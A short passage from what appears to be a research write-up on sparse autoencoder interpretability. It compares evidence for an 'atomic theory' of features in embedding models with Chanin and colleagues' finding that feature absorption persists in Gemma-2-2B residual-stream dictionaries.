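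So far, the evidence for the atomic theory comes only from embedding models. Peng and colleagues suggest testing it next on the residual streams of language models. Chanin and colleagues studied residual streams and concluded that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity is unlikely to eliminate absorption. The public Gemma-2-2B autoencoders they used had at most about 65,000 features, half as many as the largest dictionaries in the embedding study.
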